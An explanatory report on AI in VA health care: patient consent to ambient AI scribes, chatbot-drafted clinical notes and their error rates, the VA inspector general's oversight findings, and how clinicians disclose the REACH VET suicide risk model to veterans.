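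Actual refusals seem to be far rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large health system based in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses. Kaiser's standard procedures included signs and spoken explanations. Many patients were probably happy to help their doctors, but a patient who only walked past a sign wasn't really asked, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how many would have agreed if asked directly. If the VA publishes a refusal rate, it should also publish the wording that staff used.

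### Lawsuits over recordings

On April 8, 2026, patients filed a proposed class action against two California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. They allege that the health systems used Abridge, an AI scribe, to record and transcribe confidential conversations without consent. The law firm Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* explains that the claims rest on California privacy laws and the Federal Wiretap Act, and that the recordings allegedly went to external servers.

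These allegations concern how two health systems used the product, and they aren't evidence that the VA, which uses the same supplier, records veterans without asking. A win for the patients also wouldn't settle what the law requires of the VA. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, but such state laws probably don't bind VA hospitals, and federal wiretap law generally requires only one participant's agreement. The VA's own recording policy would probably matter more in a veteran's complaint.

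The case does show why a vague "yes" is risky for a hospital as well as a patient. If staff keep no record of what they asked, the hospital may struggle to prove that anyone agreed. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) that consent should be separate from the usual paperwork and that patients should be able to withdraw it. She said that asking "once every 10 years is not enough."

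Patients who do agree may not be able to get the recording. A Washington State judge ruled in 2026 that a patient had no right to the audio from an exam room, comparing it to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The ruling does not bind the VA, whose patients can also request their records under the federal Privacy Act. It is unclear whether that right covers a temporary recording. With a 30-day limit like the one in Minneapolis, the audio could be gone before anyone decides whether the patient can have it.

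### How consent can fail

A clinic can ask every patient for permission and still record some who haven't meaningfully agreed. The table lists the main ways this can happen and the signs a patient or an auditor could look for.

| Failure | What the patient may notice | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | They learn about the scribe later, or never | Recordings with no note of the patient's answer |
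| Staff ask but don't explain | They agree to "help with notes" without realizing that it involves a recording | What patients understood, in interviews soon after the visit |
| The patient feels unable to refuse | Staff seem annoyed or ask again | Whether more patients refuse when someone other than the doctor asks |
| Staff treat silence as a yes | The recording starts before they answer | Written instructions, and a sample of observed visits |
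| Staff rely on an earlier yes | Nobody asks at the next visit | Dates of consent against dates of recordings |
| Staff forget a caregiver | A spouse finds out afterward | Transcripts that include someone whom nobody asked |
| Staff ignore a change of mind | The device stays on | Complaints, and the time at which recordings stopped |
| Staff give wrong information about the data | The answer differs from the hospital's notice | Staff explanations against the contract and deletion logs |

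Most of these checks need a log of every recording and a note of each patient's answer to the request for permission. Suppliers' systems presumably produce the log. None of the seven announcements mentions noting patients' answers, though clinicians may do so anyway. Without those notes, the VA could count how often staff used the scribe but not how often patients agreed to it.

A clinic's refusal rate alone doesn't show how well it informs patients and asks their permission. If nobody refuses, patients may trust the staff and have been given a good explanation, or the clinic may not be asking. Many refusals may mean that a clinic is doing a better job of informing people. Interviews with a few dozen patients at each clinic would probably show the reason faster than another national survey about attitudes to AI.

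### What a veteran can ask, refuse and check

Veterans don't have to wait for staff to raise the subject. At the start of a visit, including one by phone or video, they can ask:

- Is anything recording or transcribing this conversation?
- Which company's software is it, and who can listen to the audio?
- When does the VA delete the audio, and does it delete the transcript too?
- Will you read the whole note before you sign it?

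A provider may not know all the answers. A veteran who wants them before deciding can refuse that day and agree at a later visit.

Veterans can refuse without giving a reason. "No, please take notes yourself" is enough, and it is clearer than "I'd rather not." Veterans who accept the scribe can still ask the provider to turn it off before they discuss something private and turn it back on afterward. Anyone accompanying them can object too. The VA has told patients in several places that refusing will not affect their care, so a veteran who is pressured or gets worse service can complain to the hospital's patient advocate.

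After the visit, veterans can read the signed note through the VA's online patient portal or request a copy. The details worth checking are medications and doses, which side of the body hurts, when symptoms began, and any statement linking a condition to military service. Leaving out a symptom the veteran mentioned may matter as much as a mistake, since a missing detail can lead to repeat appointments and extra paperwork, as Oliverio points out. Veterans who find an error can ask the provider to correct it and can formally request that the record be amended. They should do so within 30 days if they can, and ask the VA in writing to keep the audio until it has dealt with the request.

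## Finding chatbot text in medical records

A patient who refuses the Ambient AI Scribe can still end up with an AI-written note. The doctor may type a few lines during the visit, paste them into a chat tool afterward and copy the result into the record. VHA had no label for such text when VA OIG reviewed the tools, so neither the patient nor the VA could later tell where it came from.

### From the chat window to the record

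The VA has approved both VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat for work with patient information. In October 2025, staff could upload up to 20 PDFs at a time to VA GPT and three files a day to Copilot Chat, according to training slides from the VA Library Network, *Intro to genAI and Prompt Engineering* (2025).

A clinician might paste rough notes, a transcript of the visit or older parts of the record into a chatbot along with a prompt. Once the chatbot's draft is in the record, readers can't reliably identify it by its style, because AI-written clinical text is often indistinguishable from an expert's, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

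The training slides told staff to check the output for errors, bias and missing information before using it, but did not tell them to mark the text as AI-written or mention it to patients. The slides were a librarians' introduction rather than clinical policy, but VA OIG also found no process for labeling such text.

The public inventory presents VA GPT as a tool for administrative tasks, according to MeriTalk. A veteran who read that would probably think of emails and meeting agendas rather than their own medical chart.

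### What VA OIG reviewed

VA OIG opened its national review on October 14, 2025, and a government shutdown interrupted the work from October 20 to November 12. On January 15, 2026, before finishing the review, VA OIG published a short memorandum warning the Under Secretary for Health that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Task & Purpose pointed out that the memorandum contained no specific cases in which the tools had put patients at risk.

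The inspectors held their last interview on February 2, finished their analysis on February 5 and published the full report on June 11. Its findings therefore describe the VA as it was that winter, apart from a few updates the department supplied.

They read policies, internal documents, messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VHA and the VA's technology office. They list no patient interviews and no comparison of notes with what happened at appointments. This method could show which safeguards the VA lacked, but not how many notes contain AI-written text or how many of those are wrong.

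The VA had no way to measure how often clinicians used the tools for patient care. The best evidence came from an app that two VHA employees created for colleagues to share prompts. VA OIG found 135 prompts there and classed 79 of them as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing care and six for other purposes.

The inspectors treated these prompts as a sample of everything staff write, but the sample wasn't random. A single shared prompt might have produced a thousand notes or none, and clinicians who don't share their prompts aren't represented. The app is good evidence that staff wanted the tools for clinical notes, but not that 59% of chat tool use is clinical.

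The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools* reported that VA OIG had found more than 15,000 staff using the tools, but that figure isn't in VA OIG's report. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post, plausibly suggests that someone added the active users of two AI discussion sites on Microsoft Teams, 10,997 and 4,835. Some people probably used both sites, and discussing AI isn't the same as using it on a patient's record. VA GPT alone had more than 95,000 users, but nobody knows how many of them used it for patient care.

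### Why no safety report mentioned AI

VA and military medical teams record errors and near misses in a shared database, the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system (Health.mil, *Defense Health Agency, Veterans Health Administration Collaboration Standardizes Patient Safety Reporting*, 2024). The database receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

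Staff who come across an AI error are unlikely to recognize it and record it as one. They would have to notice that a note is wrong, find out that a chat tool wrote it, and say so in the report. Suppose a tool leaves a blood thinner out of a summary, and a doctor who relies on the summary prescribes a drug that interacts with the blood thinner. The doctor would probably report a medication error, having no reason to suspect AI.

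The person filing an incident report had no AI category to choose. The AI lead at VHA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a patient safety manager might classify an incident by its outcome and never identify the AI tool's role. The AI lead called this "very tricky" and said, "We don't have the best answer yet."

The reports never mention AI, which is a reason to doubt them. The VA's 2025 inventory listed 138 AI uses in operation, many of them medical, and a search for any mention of AI should have found reports about those too. It's hard to believe that none of them had ever played a part in a near miss. More likely, staff don't record AI as a cause. But the inspectors did not identify any patient whom a chat tool had harmed, so the search is very weak evidence for or against harm.

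In 2025 the center asked the Defense Health Agency, its partner in the system, to add AI to the list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision. The center also had little contact with the officials who introduced the chat tools. Its AI lead reported a single meeting about AI with VHA's Digital Health Office and said that further approaches had not produced a joint working group. Staffing may be part of the reason. Interviewees told VA OIG that the National AI Institute, which is part of that office, had only three staff.

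### Search engine or scribe?

VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasized to VA OIG the responsibility of the person using them. On this view, the VA does not need to test every prompt, just as it does not need to test every web search, and the clinician who signs a note is responsible for its contents. The department did not classify either tool as high-impact.

The watchdog called the analogy flawed because the tools write new text, such as a note drafted from a visit transcript. The scribe does much the same job, and the VA does classify the scribe as high-impact.

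The analogy was also odd because neither tool could search the web during the review. The VA Library Network told staff that VA GPT's information ended in October 2023, and it listed other products, such as Perplexity, under "Search Chatbots." The VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat. Web search makes the comparison fairer when a doctor looks up a drug, but not when the tool drafts a note.

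VA leaders argued more convincingly that the chat tools have no single purpose. One told the inspectors that the tools are "not purpose-built as clinical solutions." A scribe has one job, which the VA can test, while staff use chat tools for everything from performance reviews to finding broken web links, and nobody could test every possible use. But the federal rules apply to uses of AI, so the VA could treat writing clinical notes as a high-impact use of VA GPT without treating performance reviews the same way. It could then test a limited set of approved prompts and tell clinicians to use only those.

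It is still debatable whether a draft note is "a principal basis" for a decision, as the high-impact category requires, because the clinician is supposed to correct the draft first. But the next doctor may have only the finished note to rely on.

The inspectors mainly criticized VA leaders, who said they put rapid access to generative AI tools ahead of safeguards they thought impractical. Clinicians were using software that the VA had approved for patient information and taught them to use. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* makes it sound as if the clinicians were the ones who rushed.

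### How often a draft contains a serious error

The error rates in VA OIG's report come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, write notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations with each of 18 combinations of prompts and procedures, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

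The doctors checked the note for hallucinations (statements with no basis in the conversation) and omissions of relevant information. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
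| Major errors per note, on average | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The 44% is a share of the hallucinations, not of the notes. The study found 84 major hallucinations in 12,999 sentences, or about one in every 155 (0.65%). If each sentence carried that risk independently, a 50-sentence note would have about a 28% chance (1 − 0.9935^50) of containing at least one major hallucination before a clinician edited it. Notes in the study were shorter, averaging 29 sentences, and the same calculation gives 17% for a note of that length.

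The hallucination and omission percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Per note, major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations. The 3.45% omission rate also understates how much relevant information the notes left out, because the 49,590 sentences in its denominator include everything anyone said, whether or not it belonged in a note. A busy clinician may also find omissions harder to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

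The 28% is only a rough guide because the errors were not independent and depended heavily on the instructions. In one version, Asgari and colleagues had the model extract the facts from the conversation before writing the note. Those 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, nearly a third of the study's total. Another version produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and a third produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. When errors cluster like this, fewer notes contain an error than the calculation suggests, but notes from a bad prompt can be much worse than average.

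This is a problem for the VA because its staff write and share their own prompts, which the department does not vet. A clinician can't judge a prompt by how smoothly the resulting draft reads.

Human-written notes also contain mistakes. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their AI notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. The comparison is rough because different researchers counted the errors, but it suggests that a carefully tested tool could match or improve on clinicians' unaided notes.

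The study tested a single 2023 model, not VA GPT or Copilot Chat, and used only 25 conversations. The researchers were developing note-writing software that they hoped to supply to clinicians. They counted errors in drafts, so the results can't show how many would remain after a clinician's review.

Later models may invent less, but they still omit information. In a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced hallucinations in two of 100 clinical summaries and omissions in 25, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*. Hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6% across studies, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers in this field. The rate VA OIG cited is at the bottom of that range. The studies cover different models and tasks, and none of these figures should be treated as the VA's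 own error rate.

The VA could find its own rate without much difficulty. Clinicians could compare a few hundred drafts from its clinics with the source material, then check the signed versions. The second check would matter more to patients because it would show how well human review works.

### What the VA has promised

VA OIG made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, John Bartrum, who replied on May 19, 2026. He set April 2027 as the target for all of them.

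| Recommendation | Reply | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Define which clinical uses are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle | Guidance on staff use, with quality checks and penalties for inappropriate use |
| Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should apply to chat tools | Agreed | Guidance on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training |
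| Add AI risks to patient safety programs and train staff to report them | Agreed | Updated reporting systems and educational material |

The second reply covers four of the seven practices that federal rules require for high-impact AI: testing, impact assessment, monitoring and training. It does not mention the other three, which are human oversight, appeals and public feedback, and Bartrum did not promise to reclassify the chat tools. The target date is 15 months after the January warning, and the inspectors did not recommend that clinicians stop using the tools in the meantime.

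After the January memorandum, the VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety center a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI in VHA. The center planned to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system, and to teach staff how to recognize AI-related incidents. U.S. Medicine described this as work to allow "tagging of AI-related events." The tag would go on the incident report, not the note, so someone would still have to discover that a chat tool had written the text.

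In July 2026, VA OIG still listed all three recommendations as open. By then Bartrum had left (Kime, 2026, *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named*), and Lee Payne, a physician and retired Air Force major general, had become acting under secretary (Edwards, 2026, *VA Names Lee Payne Acting Under Secretary for Health*). Charles Worthington, the VA's chief AI officer, had announced his departure in March. In November, Bureaucracy Times reported no further progress. The inspectors addressed their recommendations to the under secretary's office, so Payne or a permanent successor is responsible for carrying them out.

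### What labeling AI-written text would take

The simplest label is a sentence that the clinician adds by hand. VA OIG's own disclosure is a model for this. Its inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents for the June report. In an appendix, they named the tool, explained how they had used it, said they had checked its output against the sources, and took responsibility for the result. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported that the watchdog also uses the tool in its inspections of health care facilities.

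A clinician could do the same in one line: "Drafted with VA GPT from my visit notes; I have checked and edited it." This takes a few seconds and needs no new software, but it depends on clinicians remembering and being willing to do it. The planned penalties for inappropriate use could make them reluctant to admit that they used a chat tool. The VA could avoid this by making clear that it won't punish anyone for an honest label and will reserve penalties for conduct such as putting patient data into an unapproved product. The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI takes a similar approach to mistakes, calling for voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events.

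An automatic label would be more reliable. For example, the VA could put a button in its medical record software that opens the chat tool and inserts the draft with a hidden tag containing the date, the tool's version and the prompt. If a popular prompt turned out to omit allergies, staff could find every note drafted with it and check them. The VA would have to pay for changes to its record software, and for some years it would need them in both its old system and its replacement. It would also have to block or discourage copying and pasting, which would bypass the tag. Patients wouldn't see the tag, so the note would still need a visible line for them.

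The VA would also have to decide how much AI involvement requires a label. Spelling corrections shouldn't require one, or labels would appear on almost everything. A workable rule would be to label any passage in which the tool wrote or summarized clinical content, even if the clinician edited it. UC San Diego Health already labels edited AI drafts of messages to patients. The label should stay with the passage when someone copies it into a later note.

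Chatbot text is harder to find in notes already in the record, and VA OIG found that the department had no means of identifying it there. Staff sign in to VA GPT with their VA credentials, so if the VA keeps their conversations, it could in principle compare the chatbot's drafts with notes written around the same time. Software that guesses whether AI wrote a passage would be a poor substitute, because it could wrongly flag a clinician's own writing and miss drafts that someone had edited.

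### Reading and correcting a record now

For now, the best way to find out is to ask the clinician: "Did you use VA GPT, Copilot or any other AI tool to write or summarize this?" The federal AI rules don't require clinicians to answer, but most probably would. If veterans object to AI-written notes, it helps to mention chat tools specifically, since a clinician may take a refusal of the scribe to mean only that the patient doesn't want a recording.

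The plan, which covers tests, prescriptions and follow-up, is worth reading closely because major hallucinations were most common there in Asgari and colleagues' study. Statements that something is absent, such as "no chest pain," are also worth checking, because 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which mostly contradicted what someone had said. Veterans can check for omissions by writing down their symptoms, medicines and questions before the appointment and comparing that list with the note.

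A veteran doesn't have to prove that AI wrote a mistake to get it corrected. A message to the clinician may be enough. If it isn't, the veteran can send a written request to the medical center's privacy officer, quoting the incorrect sentence, stating what it should say and attaching any evidence, such as a prescription label. Under the Privacy Act, the VA must acknowledge the request within ten working days. If it refuses, it must give its reason and explain how to appeal. A veteran who loses the appeal can add a short statement of disagreement, which the VA must include when it later discloses the disputed passage.

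Correcting one note may not be enough. If a clinician has since used a chat tool to summarize the record, the mistake may have spread to the summary and then to other notes. The veteran can ask the clinician to check later entries for the same error. If the clinician confirms that a chat tool caused the error, the veteran can also ask for a patient safety report that names the tool.

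## Telling patients about risk scores and image readers

Some of the VA's AI runs when the patient isn't there, so asking a doctor about chat tools won't reveal it. The best-known example is the VA's suicide risk model, REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment), which searches patients' health records. A clinician is supposed to contact each veteran the model flags, but might not mention that a computer model prompted the call.

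### How REACH VET picks patients

VHA staff run the REACH VET model each month on the records of everyone who has had VHA care in the past two years. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, it estimates each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days and lists the top 0.1% at each medical facility. At the seven facilities examined in GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), the lists for June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names. Because the cutoff is a rank and not a level of risk, the list is never empty, and a veteran could be on it at one hospital but not at another with higher-risk patients.

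The first version, which went national in 2017, used 61 variables. An earlier research model had 381, and Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor of health care policy, helped cut the number with a statistical method that drops variables that add little. He explained in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that beyond a certain point, more variables make the predictions worse.

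The Department of Veterans Affairs' *REACH VET* (2018) lists the model's variables, which range from obvious ones, such as a suicide attempt in the past month, a recent stay in a psychiatric ward or a diagnosis of depression, to less obvious ones, such as arthritis, head and neck cancer, or a prescription for statins. The model uses them because they improve its predictions, whether or not they cause suicide. As a result, it flags some veterans who have never reported suicidal thoughts. One official told GAO that the model had flagged newly diagnosed cancer patients because they had spent so much time in the hospital.

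A coordinator at each facility opens the list on a dashboard, then chooses and notifies a clinician for each veteran, usually one who already treats them. This should take no more than a week. In the following week, the clinician should review the veteran's care, look for gaps such as missed appointments, contact the veteran and record all this in a note. The clinician might suggest a safety plan, which sets out what the veteran can do and whom to call in a crisis, but the program doesn't require any particular treatment.

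These steps apply in full only the first time a veteran appears on a facility's list. After that, the clinician decides whether to contact the veteran again. GAO counted 351,234 flags for 98,814 veterans between February 2017 and June 2021, so 72% of the flags were repeats. More than 1,400 veterans were flagged over 20 times. A veteran whose doctor explained the program once, years ago, may not know that the model still flags them every month.

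### The missing risk factors for women

In 2024 the Fuller Project, a news organization that reports on women, criticized the model's choice of variables. The model counted being a white man as a risk factor and gave extra weight to men who were divorced or widowed, but not to any group of women. It left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, although both are linked to a higher risk of suicide among women veterans.

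The omission affected many people. One in three women veterans tells a VA provider she has experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men. Paulette Yazzie, an Air Force veteran, called it "offensive that VA could rationalize overlooking women veterans at risk of suicide."

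The method may explain part of the problem. Most VHA patients are men, so a factor that matters mainly to women adds little to the model's overall accuracy, even if it matters a great deal to them. Women made up 7.0% of the patients the model placed in its top tier in 2017 and 2018, and 7.5% of those in the tier just below. These figures don't show whether the model missed a larger proportion of the at-risk women than of the at-risk men.

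Government Executive (2024) reported that Senator Jon Tester had proposed a bill that would have required the VA to add "risk factors weighted for women." The VA then changed the model. According to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, REACH VET 2.0 has been in use since June 2025. It includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity.

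Dropping race doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Other variables, such as where a person lives, can partly stand in for race, so the VA has to compare results across groups. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that version 2.0 performs equitably across demographic groups and identifies more of the patients at risk. Its developers used records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019.

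The new version has 650 predictors and combines several models, which may make it better at finding people at risk but harder to explain to them. With the old version, clinicians could see which facts in a patient's record had raised the score and go through them with the patient. That will be harder with hundreds of small influences.

### Fewer recorded attempts, but no measurable effect on deaths

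A simple before-and-after comparison would make any program of this kind look more effective than it is, because the model flags people at their worst and many would have improved anyway. To account for this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, combined three comparisons using records of 173,313 people. They measured how patients changed from the six months before a flag to the six months after it, and compared that change with the change among patients whom the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. They then adjusted for trends among patients just below the cutoff in both periods.

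The share of flagged patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points after the flag. Among similar patients before the program, it fell by 7 points. Among patients just below the cutoff, it fell by 4 points during the program and 3 points before it. The program's apparent effect is therefore a reduction of (10 − 4) − (7 − 3), or 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points.

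| Outcome over six months | Adjusted difference linked to REACH VET |
|---|---|
| Recorded suicide attempt | 5 percentage points less likely |
| New safety plan, for patients without a recent one | 8 percentage points more likely |
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per person |
| Mental health admissions to the hospital | 0.08 fewer per person |
| Days with an emergency department visit | 0.03 fewer per person |
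| Death by suicide | No detectable difference |

The size of the effect on attempts is uncertain, since adjusting for only two characteristics more than doubled it. The groups' trends also differed slightly before the flags, which weakens the comparison. But clinicians who pay closer attention to a patient may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the program look less effective than it is.

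Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no link between the program and deaths. Their estimate for suicide at 24 months was 8% lower with the program, but the data were consistent with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year, so the program may save some lives that the study could not detect. All three researchers work for the VA, as do most of those who carried out the first evaluation.

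Worthington told Congress in 2025 that REACH VET had identified more than 130,000 veterans and was "reducing suicide attempts." The 2021 evaluation supports his claim about attempts, but both evaluations covered the old version of the program. Kessler also doubts that the program screens the best group of veterans. He said that a different model, applied only to recently hospitalized veterans, would identify three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same effort.

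Neither evaluation settles whether clinicians should tell veterans about the model. McCarthy and colleagues could not determine whether patients did better because of the program's call, safety plan or extra appointments. They also didn't compare veterans who heard about the model with veterans who didn't.

### What clinicians are supposed to say

According to GAO, VHA guidance requires the clinician to notify veterans of their "increased statistical risk status." VA staff have instead described telling the patient as recommended unless it would do harm. The VA has also used several wordings.

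In its 2018 overview, the department told clinicians to tell veterans about REACH VET and explain that they "may benefit from enhanced care." It offered a training video on how to raise the subject and a sample script in which the clinician mentions risk factors in the veteran's medical record. The department's *VA-REACH VET Updates Install Guide* (2023) includes a standard entry for the clinician's note, which records that the veteran has heard about their "high statistical risk for suicide and other adverse outcomes." Matthew Miller, the VA's executive director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that the conversations are not scripted.

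| Wording | What the veteran hears | Suicide mentioned? | Computer model mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 overview | They may benefit from enhanced care | Not necessarily | Depends how the clinician describes REACH VET |
| Sample script | A program uses their record to find risks such as hospitalization and death from illness or suicide | Yes | No, only a "program" |
| 2023 note entry | They are at high statistical risk | Yes | No |
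| Miller's example, 2025 | They are at elevated risk, and the VA would like to offer help | Yes | No |

A clinician could follow any of these and tell the veteran about the risk without mentioning the AI. The veteran would then think a person had read their chart and become worried.

The VA explained this more plainly to the public when it announced the program in 2017, saying that a "predictive model" analyzes existing data from veterans' health records. But few veterans are likely to remember that announcement when they get a call.

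### What veterans hear in practice

The best available count, from the program's early days, covers 313 flagged veterans in one large VA health care system. Clinicians contacted 207 of them as part of the review but recorded telling only 22, or 7% of the 313, that they were at high statistical risk. Some clinicians may have told patients without writing it down, and others may have thought telling patients would do harm or not known how to explain the risk.

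In March 2017, clinicians tried to reach 43% of flagged veterans, according to McCarthy. In September 2021, they tried to reach 99%, and 89% of those attempts succeeded. But these figures don't show whether clinicians told veterans about REACH VET, since a clinician can ask how a veteran is sleeping without mentioning the program.

The VA could probably produce a better figure without a new survey. Its note template includes a data field called "REACH VET STATISTICAL RISK DISCUSSED." If clinicians fill it in reliably, the department could publish the share of newly flagged veterans at each hospital whose clinicians discussed their risk with them. It would need to add a field to record whether the clinician mentioned the model.

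Veterans can also check their medical records for the coordinator's entry, which is titled "REACH VET Coordinator Note" and includes standard text describing the patient as someone "who might benefit from enhanced treatment." A veteran who gets an unexpected call can ask whether REACH VET prompted it and which facts in the record contributed, and correct any that are wrong.

### Distress, coercion and trust

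Clinicians understandably fear that telling people they are at high risk of suicide could make them feel hopeless. Researchers asked 102 veterans in a VA psychiatric ward to read three versions of the conversation and imagine receiving their favorite. Of those who answered, 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless afterward, and seven people agreed. At least 69% rated each version as caring. In the most popular version, the clinician named the specific risk factors in the chart and asked for the veteran's own ideas, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

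These results are encouraging but limited. The veterans were reacting to a script, not a real call, and nearly half of those who received the questionnaire didn't return it. The respondents were also already in psychiatric care, and a cancer patient who has never thought about suicide might find the news much stranger.

Of the 62 patients interviewed for *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, at three health systems outside the VA, 13 feared that it could cause distress. Thirteen, almost all of them different people, feared what the health system might do to them. Some had been hospitalized involuntarily or had police come to their home. Careful wording alone won't reassure people with this second fear, who need to know what happens after a flag. A VA clinician can tell veterans that REACH VET calls for a review and a conversation, not a hospital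 stay. The clinician shouldn't promise more, because what the veteran says in that conversation may call for urgent help.

Fifty of the 62 found it acceptable for staff to contact patients at risk, and none of those contacted reported getting worse as a result. But the two health systems trying out the model had deliberately not told patients about it. The results are therefore evidence that people tolerate being contacted, but they don't show how people would react to learning about the model.

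A psychologist told MDedge that veterans' reactions to the real calls range from gratitude to "Leave me alone!" David Shulkin, who led the VA when the program started, recalled hearing about veterans who asked how the caller had known this was the worst time of their lives. If those accounts are accurate, these veterans welcomed the call but didn't know what had prompted it.

Patients' surprise may be easier to prevent than their distress. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot, unconnected with the VA, whose users could get a call from a clinician after giving a worrying answer on a questionnaire. They appreciated the call, but it surprised them even when they remembered a notice that it might happen. Several wanted a more explicit warning. The VA could give every patient one at an annual checkup, so that nobody wonders why the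 doctor is raising the subject.

On balance, clinicians should normally mention the model when they call. Saying nothing is risky too, because a veteran who later finds the coordinator's note may wonder what else the VA has kept back. An honest explanation needn't be frightening. In the 2021 evaluation, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans died by suicide within six months, or about one in 360. A clinician can explain that this rate is far above average for VA patients, and that the great majority of people on the list did not die this way.

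There should be exceptions, for example when a patient is in crisis and needs help before an explanation. The VA's template already lets clinicians record that contact would be clinically inappropriate. They could use a similar entry to record that they chose to contact a patient without mentioning the model, with a date for raising it later.

Veterans who are in crisis, or worried about someone who is, can reach the Veterans Crisis Line at any hour, without waiting for a call, by dialing 988 and pressing 1 or by texting 838255.

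### Is a human always involved?

VA officials have answered concerns about these tools by pointing to the staff who use them. Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025) gives their position in its headline, and Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) reported that the tools for identifying veterans at high risk "always include human outreach."

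The statement fits what is known about who decides on treatment under REACH VET. The model produces a list, and a clinician chooses what to do about it. But the claim about outreach is too strong. Clinicians don't have to contact veterans again after a repeat flag, and in the program's first months they didn't try to reach most of the people on the list. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams still made it hard to pursue veterans who didn't respond.

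The model also largely determines who gets this extra attention, since nobody reviews the patients just below the cutoff as part of the program. VHA staff are still supposed to ask every patient, including these, about suicidal thoughts at least once a year.

In September 2025, Rep. Nikki Budzinski pressed the VA to promise that AI would never replace people in suicide prevention. Evan Carey of the National AI Institute replied that the department did "not currently have any plans that I'm aware of" to use AI for treatment in place of providers. His reply covered only current plans and didn't commit the VA to anything later.

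The VA's 2024 inventory listed three other tools for finding veterans at risk. One estimates the chance of a suicide- or overdose-related event in the next year. Another searches clinical notes from specialist PTSD care for signs of suicidal thinking. The third looks for veterans who have both access to a gun and an active opioid use disorder. A veteran who mentioned a gun to a doctor in confidence might particularly want to know that software could use the remark. If they found out by accident, they might say less next time.

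Human involvement doesn't mean that veterans are told about the AI, and a planned use shows this most clearly. The 2025 inventory includes a project, still in development, to analyze the sound and language of calls to the Veterans Crisis Line for signs of imminent suicide risk, Nextgov/FCW reported. If the VA used it during live calls, a trained person could answer every call and make every decision, and callers could still not know that software was assessing their voices. The VA would need to tell them without delaying the call or making them hang up. A notice on the website and a short answer for callers who ask would be safer than a recorded warning before anyone picks up.

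### A colored box on the colonoscopy screen

AI that reads medical images raises a milder version of the same problem. During a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera through the bowel and watches the video for growths. An AI system analyzes the video as it plays and typically draws a colored box around anything that looks like a polyp. Sometimes the box surrounds only a bubble or a fold, so the doctor takes a closer look and decides whether there is anything to remove.

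The VA reports that its system increases the odds of finding adenomas by 21%, but the share of patients in whom doctors find them rises by less than that. If the share were 40% without the software, it would be about 45% with it. Some of the additional growths would never have become cancer, and removing any growth carries a small risk of bleeding.

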